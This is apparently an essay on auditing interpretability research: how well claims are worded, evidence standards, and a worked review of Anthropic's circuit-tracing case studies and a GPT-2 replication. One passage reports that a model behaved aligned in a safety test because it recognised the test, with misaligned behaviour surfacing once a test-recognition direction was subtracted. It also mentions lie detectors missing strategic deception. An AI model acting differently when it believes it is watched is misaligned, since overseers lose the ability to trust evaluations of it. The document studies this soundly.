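A fairer audit would check what depends on the strong reading. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, did this for 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. A claim counted as rhetorical if the paper only mentioned in passing that the reasoning makes a model interpretable, and as load-bearing if a method or safety argument would fail unless the written reasoning matched the model's real computation. In 21.7% of papers, the claim was load-bearing. A language model did the classification here too,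 so the exact figure is uncertain. The same check would work well for claims about circuits and features, and authors can apply it to their own drafts.

Another objection is that authors will paste the same list of assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu respond that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate, but that relies on reviewers having the time and skill. Lin and Liu's fourth rule is a better safeguard, because it requires authors to name a finding that would count against an assumption, which they can't copy from an unrelated paper. Lin and Liu also point out that the rules don't apply to papers that make no causal claim.

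The most fundamental objection comes from *pragmatic interpretability*, which judges research by measurable usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a more distant goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and learned little from better reconstruction scores. It learned more from a proxy task that tested its prediction that probes built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. For the most part, they didn't.

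The team's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete account of the mechanism to learn that the original rate was misleadingly low.

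Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. As an example of what happens otherwise, they cite SAE probes, which failed on new data. The DeepMind team similarly worries that a lie detector reacting only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

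The two sides overlap. The DeepMind team accepts a falsifiable prediction about a network as a proxy task, so a good case study can qualify. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want to judge research by the decisions it makes possible, but they also ask whether an intervention leaves unrelated behaviour alone and whether the finding holds across training seeds and models. They want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning too, which a purely causal standard doesn't require. The word "useful" also needs a definition. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that pragmatic research will remain ambiguous about what works until someone formally defines a "concrete task".

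Even a useful result needs careful wording. "Subtracting the direction raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%" describes the effect of an intervention. "Subtracting the direction *revealed* misaligned behaviour" also implies that the model would have behaved this way if it hadn't recognised the test. That further claim is doubtful if subtracting random directions of the same size has a similar effect, and reasonable otherwise.

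### One claim worded four ways

An invented draft titled "How Language Models Track Quotations" says, "We have found the circuit that language models use to encode quotations." "The" implies that there is only one circuit, "language models" covers far more models than anyone tested, "use" describes what happens without intervention, and "encode" is ambiguous. The right replacement depends on what the authors did.

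| What the authors have | Sentence | Title |
|---|---|---|
| An illustration | "A feature for quotations might be active on the dialogue in this page and inactive on the narration." | "What Would a Quotation Feature Look Like?" |
| A passed sanity check | "The probe reached 92% accuracy on the trained model, and none of 19 random networks matched it (average 84%)." | "Training Improves the Decoding of Quotations in One Small Model" |
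| A single case study | "In one small model, patching three heads restored 83% of the preference for a closing mark in news reports. The heads also tracked long quotations, which counts against a rival explanation based on recent quotation marks." | "Three Heads That Help a Small Model Close Quotations in News Reports" |
| A general finding | "In all 20 models we trained with one recipe, a new search found at most five heads whose patching restored 80% of the preference, in news, fiction and legal texts." | "A Few Heads Are Enough to Restore Quotation Closing Across 20 Training Runs" |

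The first sentence needs no evidence because of the word "might". By the formula for runs of successes, the 20 successes in the last sentence support the claim that more than 86% of models trained with that recipe would give the same result. It would still be wrong to put "language models" in the title without a qualification, since all 20 models share a recipe.

Limitations paragraphs tend to be too vague. A typical one is "Our study has limitations. We examined only a few settings, and future work should explore others," which would fit almost any paper. It is more useful to state which conclusion is at risk and why.

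For the illustration, it can be very short:

> We chose this page because it is clear. We did not count how many pages look like it, and none of our conclusions depend on it.

For the sanity check, the authors should name the explanations that the check couldn't rule out:

> Random networks show how well a probe can do on an untrained model, but not whether our probe detects quotations or just chatty language. If the probe also responded to chatty text outside quotations, our label would be wrong. We also did not test whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

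For the case study, they can apply Lin and Liu's fourth and fifth rules to the assumption that matters most:

> We assume that patching does not activate a route the model does not normally use. Removing the part of the patch that cannot affect the output lowered the restored preference only from 83% to 79%, which supports this assumption but does not prove it. If the assumption is false, these heads can still change the output, but the model may not normally rely on them. Patching failed on 14 of 200 passages, mostly nested quotations.

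For the general finding, the authors have to say what the models had in common and in what sense the results agreed:

> All 20 models have the same architecture and training data, so the result may not hold for larger models or other training recipes. We compared the number of heads and the effect of patching them but did not work out what each head does, so models that look alike on these measures may close quotations by different mechanisms.

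## Judging a paper: a worked audit

Authors know how each example came to be in their paper, but a reviewer has to work it out from the finished text. It is easiest to take one example at a time:

1. List every example, including those that appear only in figures or appendices.
2. Label the use the paper makes of it: an illustration, part of a sanity check, or evidence in a case study. If the paper uses it in two ways, hold it to the more demanding standard.
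3. Find out how the authors chose it and how many others they tried. If they don't say, write "not stated" instead of guessing.
4. Find the checks and interventions behind it, and ask which rival explanations they could have exposed. If the method comes from another paper, look at how well that paper tested it.
5. Compare the wording with the result. Start with the title, abstract and introduction, because many readers get no further.

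### Guidelines for auditors

Lan and colleagues give auditors a similar starting point, with a guideline for each of four common pitfalls:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability illusion | A plausible explanation fails on broader or altered data | Tests on altered inputs and on kinds of text the authors had set aside |
| Cherry-picking | The paper shows only favourable tasks or examples | Results on random or complete data, with failures reported |
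| Missing sanity checks | Nobody ran the method on a random model or scrambled labels | A null model on which the result gets worse |
| No causal validation | The claim rests on correlation or description | Ablation, patching, or tests of necessity and sufficiency |

They don't present these as finished standards. They mainly want to persuade researchers to develop guidelines together through continuous open review. They say nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a study "a false sense of rigor".

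A study can meet most of the table's criteria and still give an incomplete explanation, as Stander and colleagues' would have after they trained 128 permutation networks and intervened on them. A study can also miss an item without much harm. For example, a random network is a poor comparison for an experiment on how a model names the capital of Texas, because a random network can't name it at all. A better comparison would be to change features unrelated to Texas by the same amount.

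### From a model to a graph

Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 suit this kind of audit because they rely on case studies and disclose a good deal about how the researchers chose them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

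The method swaps parts of the model that are hard to interpret for parts that are easier:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. This is a transcoder in which each feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Substitute it for the model's MLP layers, which gives a *replacement model*.
3. For the prompt under study, copy the original model's attention patterns and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is wrong.
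4. Draw an *attribution graph*, with a node for each active feature and an arrow for each direct effect of one feature on another.
5. Remove the nodes and arrows that matter least, and group similar features by hand.

The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, for example, the arrow has a strength of 2.

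After step 3, the replacement model's output matches the original's because the corrections guarantee it, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest tokens. The last step typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Because the attention patterns are copied, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why.

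A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and both papers treat it as one. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Some agreement is automatic, because their technique forces features in the earlier layers to respond as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the technique doesn't guarantee.

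Ameisen and colleagues typically tried these interventions at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. This makes the effects look bigger than they would at a layer fixed in advance, although it wouldn't by itself make a model name the capital of the right state.

They also tested the graphs more broadly. One feature's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured on the second feature when the first was ablated. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later, so long chains of arrows are less trustworthy than short ones.

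### How the researchers chose their examples

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that the examples in the paper are successes. They call these examples a biased sample and offer them as existence proofs. They add that even a successful case study captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Few papers disclose this much, but the figure is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts or define "satisfying", and the researchers say the share is difficult to quantify. Satisfying results on a quarter of 40 prompts chosen for their simplicity would show much less about the method than satisfying results on a quarter of 4,000 random prompts.

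The low success rate does little to weaken the claims about individual examples, because the researchers chose each case before trying interventions on it, and named and grouped the features before measuring the results. If they kept to this order, they did not select cases for the paper based on whether the interventions worked.

At least one intervention did fail. The graphs suggested that adding features for unfamiliar names would stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan, but it didn't. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls such failures uncommon without counting them, although a count would have required no new experiments. The paper also lists where the method tends to fail, including on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, long chains of reasoning, obscure names, and questions about why a model didn't do something.

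Ameisen and colleagues report some of the failures, which are the negative cases that Lan and colleagues ask for. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer B to a feature that is active on the text following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified this option as correct. On a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words is a correction that nobody can interpret.

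### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued it with "Austin", assigning it a probability of 98%. The model may have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. The researchers then inhibited groups of features by setting them to minus twice their original value. In other runs, they inhibited the "Texas" features and added features for another place. They had found these added features with a matching prompt, such as "the state containing Oakland".

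| Intervention | Likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) |
| Inhibit "state" | Austin (91%) |
| Inhibit "Dallas" | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Texas (76%) |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento (97%) |
| Replace "Texas" with "Georgia" | Atlanta (78%) |
| Replace "Texas" with "British Columbia" | Victoria (92%) |
| Replace "Texas" with "China" | Beijing (66%) |
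| Replace "Texas" with "Byzantine Empire" | Constantinople (93%) |

All five replacements produced the right capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The "state" row shows that inhibiting a relevant group of features doesn't always destroy the answer. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital" to block the second step, the model gave the answer to the first step.

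Another shortcut is harder to rule out. The "California" features might push the model towards "Sacramento" regardless of the question, because the two often occur together. A direct test would be to add the same features to a prompt about the largest city in the state. If the model combines the state with the question, it should answer "Los Angeles".

The experiments also don't measure how much the memorised link contributes. Inhibiting "Dallas" disrupts both routes, and inhibiting "Texas" to a negative value removes the two-step route but also pushes the model away from Austin.

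The last three replacements, which use places that aren't US states, are slightly weaker evidence. The researchers multiplied the new features by eight for these places, compared with two for California and Georgia, and suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism. Large changes also make it more likely that a patch activates a route the model doesn't normally use.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that "in this example" the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. That wording fits the evidence well. But they write in their introduction that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". A handful of successes can't support that claim about frequency, and it conflicts with the limits they state in the paper: "We don't make claims about mechanisms more broadly."

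### Planning a rhyme

In the second example, the model had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When the researchers took the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. This result is more convincing because it contradicted the researchers' expectation that the model improvises and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

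They then changed these features at the line break and sampled 500 complete second lines under each condition:

| Intervention at the line break | Commonest final words |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" (34%), "it" (34%), "rabbit" (22%) |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" (44%), "habit" (26%), "rabbit" (2%) |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" (30%), several others at about 1% |
| Suppress both and add "green" | "green" (73%) |

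So the features at the line break affect the middle of the line as well as its end. With "His hunger was" already in place, suppressing "rabbit" changed the rest of the line from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end, the earlier words wouldn't have changed.

Another rival explanation is that the added feature makes the model more likely to output "green" in general. The researchers tested this with a well-chosen control, making the same change at each token in turn. It worked only at the line break, whereas a general push towards the word should have worked at least as well at tokens closer to the end of the line.

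The evidence that the model falls back on a second plan is weaker. The paper's discussion says that inhibiting "rabbit" makes the model rewrite the line to end with "habit". This is true of the model's most likely line, but "habit" became less common in the sampled lines, falling from 34% to 26%.

The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems, and report that the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. If this means 35 of 50 attempts, the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The random sample is a strength, but the scoring needs an explanation. The paper prints eight lines as successes, but one of the "rabbit" lines is "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Either the researchers also accepted related words or the line is there by mistake.

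The 70% figure covers cases where researchers insert a plan, not how often the model makes one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated, but they didn't report the number of poems. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

They also used very strong interventions, suppressing features to minus ten times their value and adding "green" at five to fifteen times its maximum. Repeating the experiment with features at the strength they naturally reach in another poem would make it clearer that the model normally works this way.

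"Compelling evidence for a planning mechanism" fairly describes the result for this couplet. The paper describes more widespread planning as a suspicion and explicitly does not claim it.

### 36 + 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph showed two routes to the answer. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

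The names of these features are more reliable than those in the other two examples. The researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they didn't have to generalise from a few favourable texts. They made many mistakes when they first named the features from ordinary text alone. For instance, they took the feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for sums that end in 5. They had no complete set of inputs for "Texas" or "rabbit", so similar mistakes could remain in those names.

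When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, whose last digit is what you would get by adding 9 to itself. By the same logic, inhibiting the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The paper would have looked more convincing with only the 98, but it would have been less accurate. The researchers report both results and advise taking such numerology "with a grain of salt".

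A better test came from outside arithmetic. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has to predict the year, 1995, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected.

One rival explanation is that the model adds the last digits and carries the 1, as taught in school. The answer 98 fits this explanation too, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. But inhibiting the last-digit features left the features for "near 92" mostly intact, which is evidence against it, because a carried 1 would have to affect the size of the sum. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "1 plus 2" would test this in the model's output, because 1 + 2 doesn't carry. The school method predicts 83, while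 the two-route explanation predicts 93.

This test matters for a second claim in the paper. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it has no insight into its own method. That conclusion holds only if the model doesn't carry the 1.

The other main rival explanation is a version of the clock algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found activation patterns in a model that fit separate calculations on circles of different sizes. Both descriptions may be partly right, since last digits repeat every ten numbers, like positions on a circle. The transcoder might also have split a smooth calculation into separate features. Ameisen and colleagues allow for this by writing that models use several heuristics "as viewed by" their transcoders, and they admit that the features may not be the simplest way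 to divide the computation.

### A replication on GPT-2 small

Outside researchers can't repeat these case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights, but they can try the method on open models. Ameisen and colleagues published training advice and the code for their graph viewer. They estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for the open model Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip.

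*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests circuit tracing on GPT-2 small. The model is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly worked out the mechanism in 2023, finding that certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years later than the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Because the mechanism is only partly known, the task is an imperfect positive control for attribution graphs.

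Goodfire reproduced the general approach. It trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, and the graph for this prompt led from the starting year to features that promote larger numbers. The team found these features without the laborious interventions of the original study.

The detailed mechanism reproduced less well. One of the most influential features promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Others work only for a narrow range of starting years, and one only for the year 11. A fairly influential feature promotes smaller numbers, which is wrong for the task. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no clear counterpart in the earlier study.

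The most likely cause is that the team chose features from the graph of a single prompt, while the 2023 study combined many. A feature that matters for 1711 may not matter for 1790. Alternatively, the transcoder may split one general mechanism into many narrow pieces. That would also affect the addition example, since Goodfire notes that its number features resemble the ones in that example.

Interventions that change the features could help decide between these explanations, but Goodfire reports none. The team also hand-picked the features it describes for being particularly clear or interesting. It says the results "replicate and validate" the method's ability to discover interesting structure. "Replicate" is fair for the general approach, but "validate" is too strong for hand-picked features with no reported interventions.

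### The verdicts

| Example | Best evidence | Still open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Five replacements of "Texas" each gave the right capital | How much the memorised link contributes, and whether a state's features promote its capital whatever the question | A good case study of one prompt. "Routinely" claims too much |
| Rhyme | Changes worked only at the line break and altered earlier words | How often the model plans without intervention, and whether it has a fallback plan | Good evidence of planning in this couplet, with mostly careful wording |
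| Addition | Features mapped on 10,000 sums, and a correct change to a citation | Whether the features match the model's own steps, and a direct test of carrying | The best-supported feature names, but the full mechanism is less certain |

All three examples qualify as case studies, because each has a clear question, a rival explanation and an intervention that could have failed. A reviewer should still ask Lindsey and colleagues to remove "routinely", state how many prompts and poems they tried, and list every intervention with its result. The most useful new experiment would be to repeat the replacements with unrelated features at the same strength, which would show how easily a large change alone can alter the answer.
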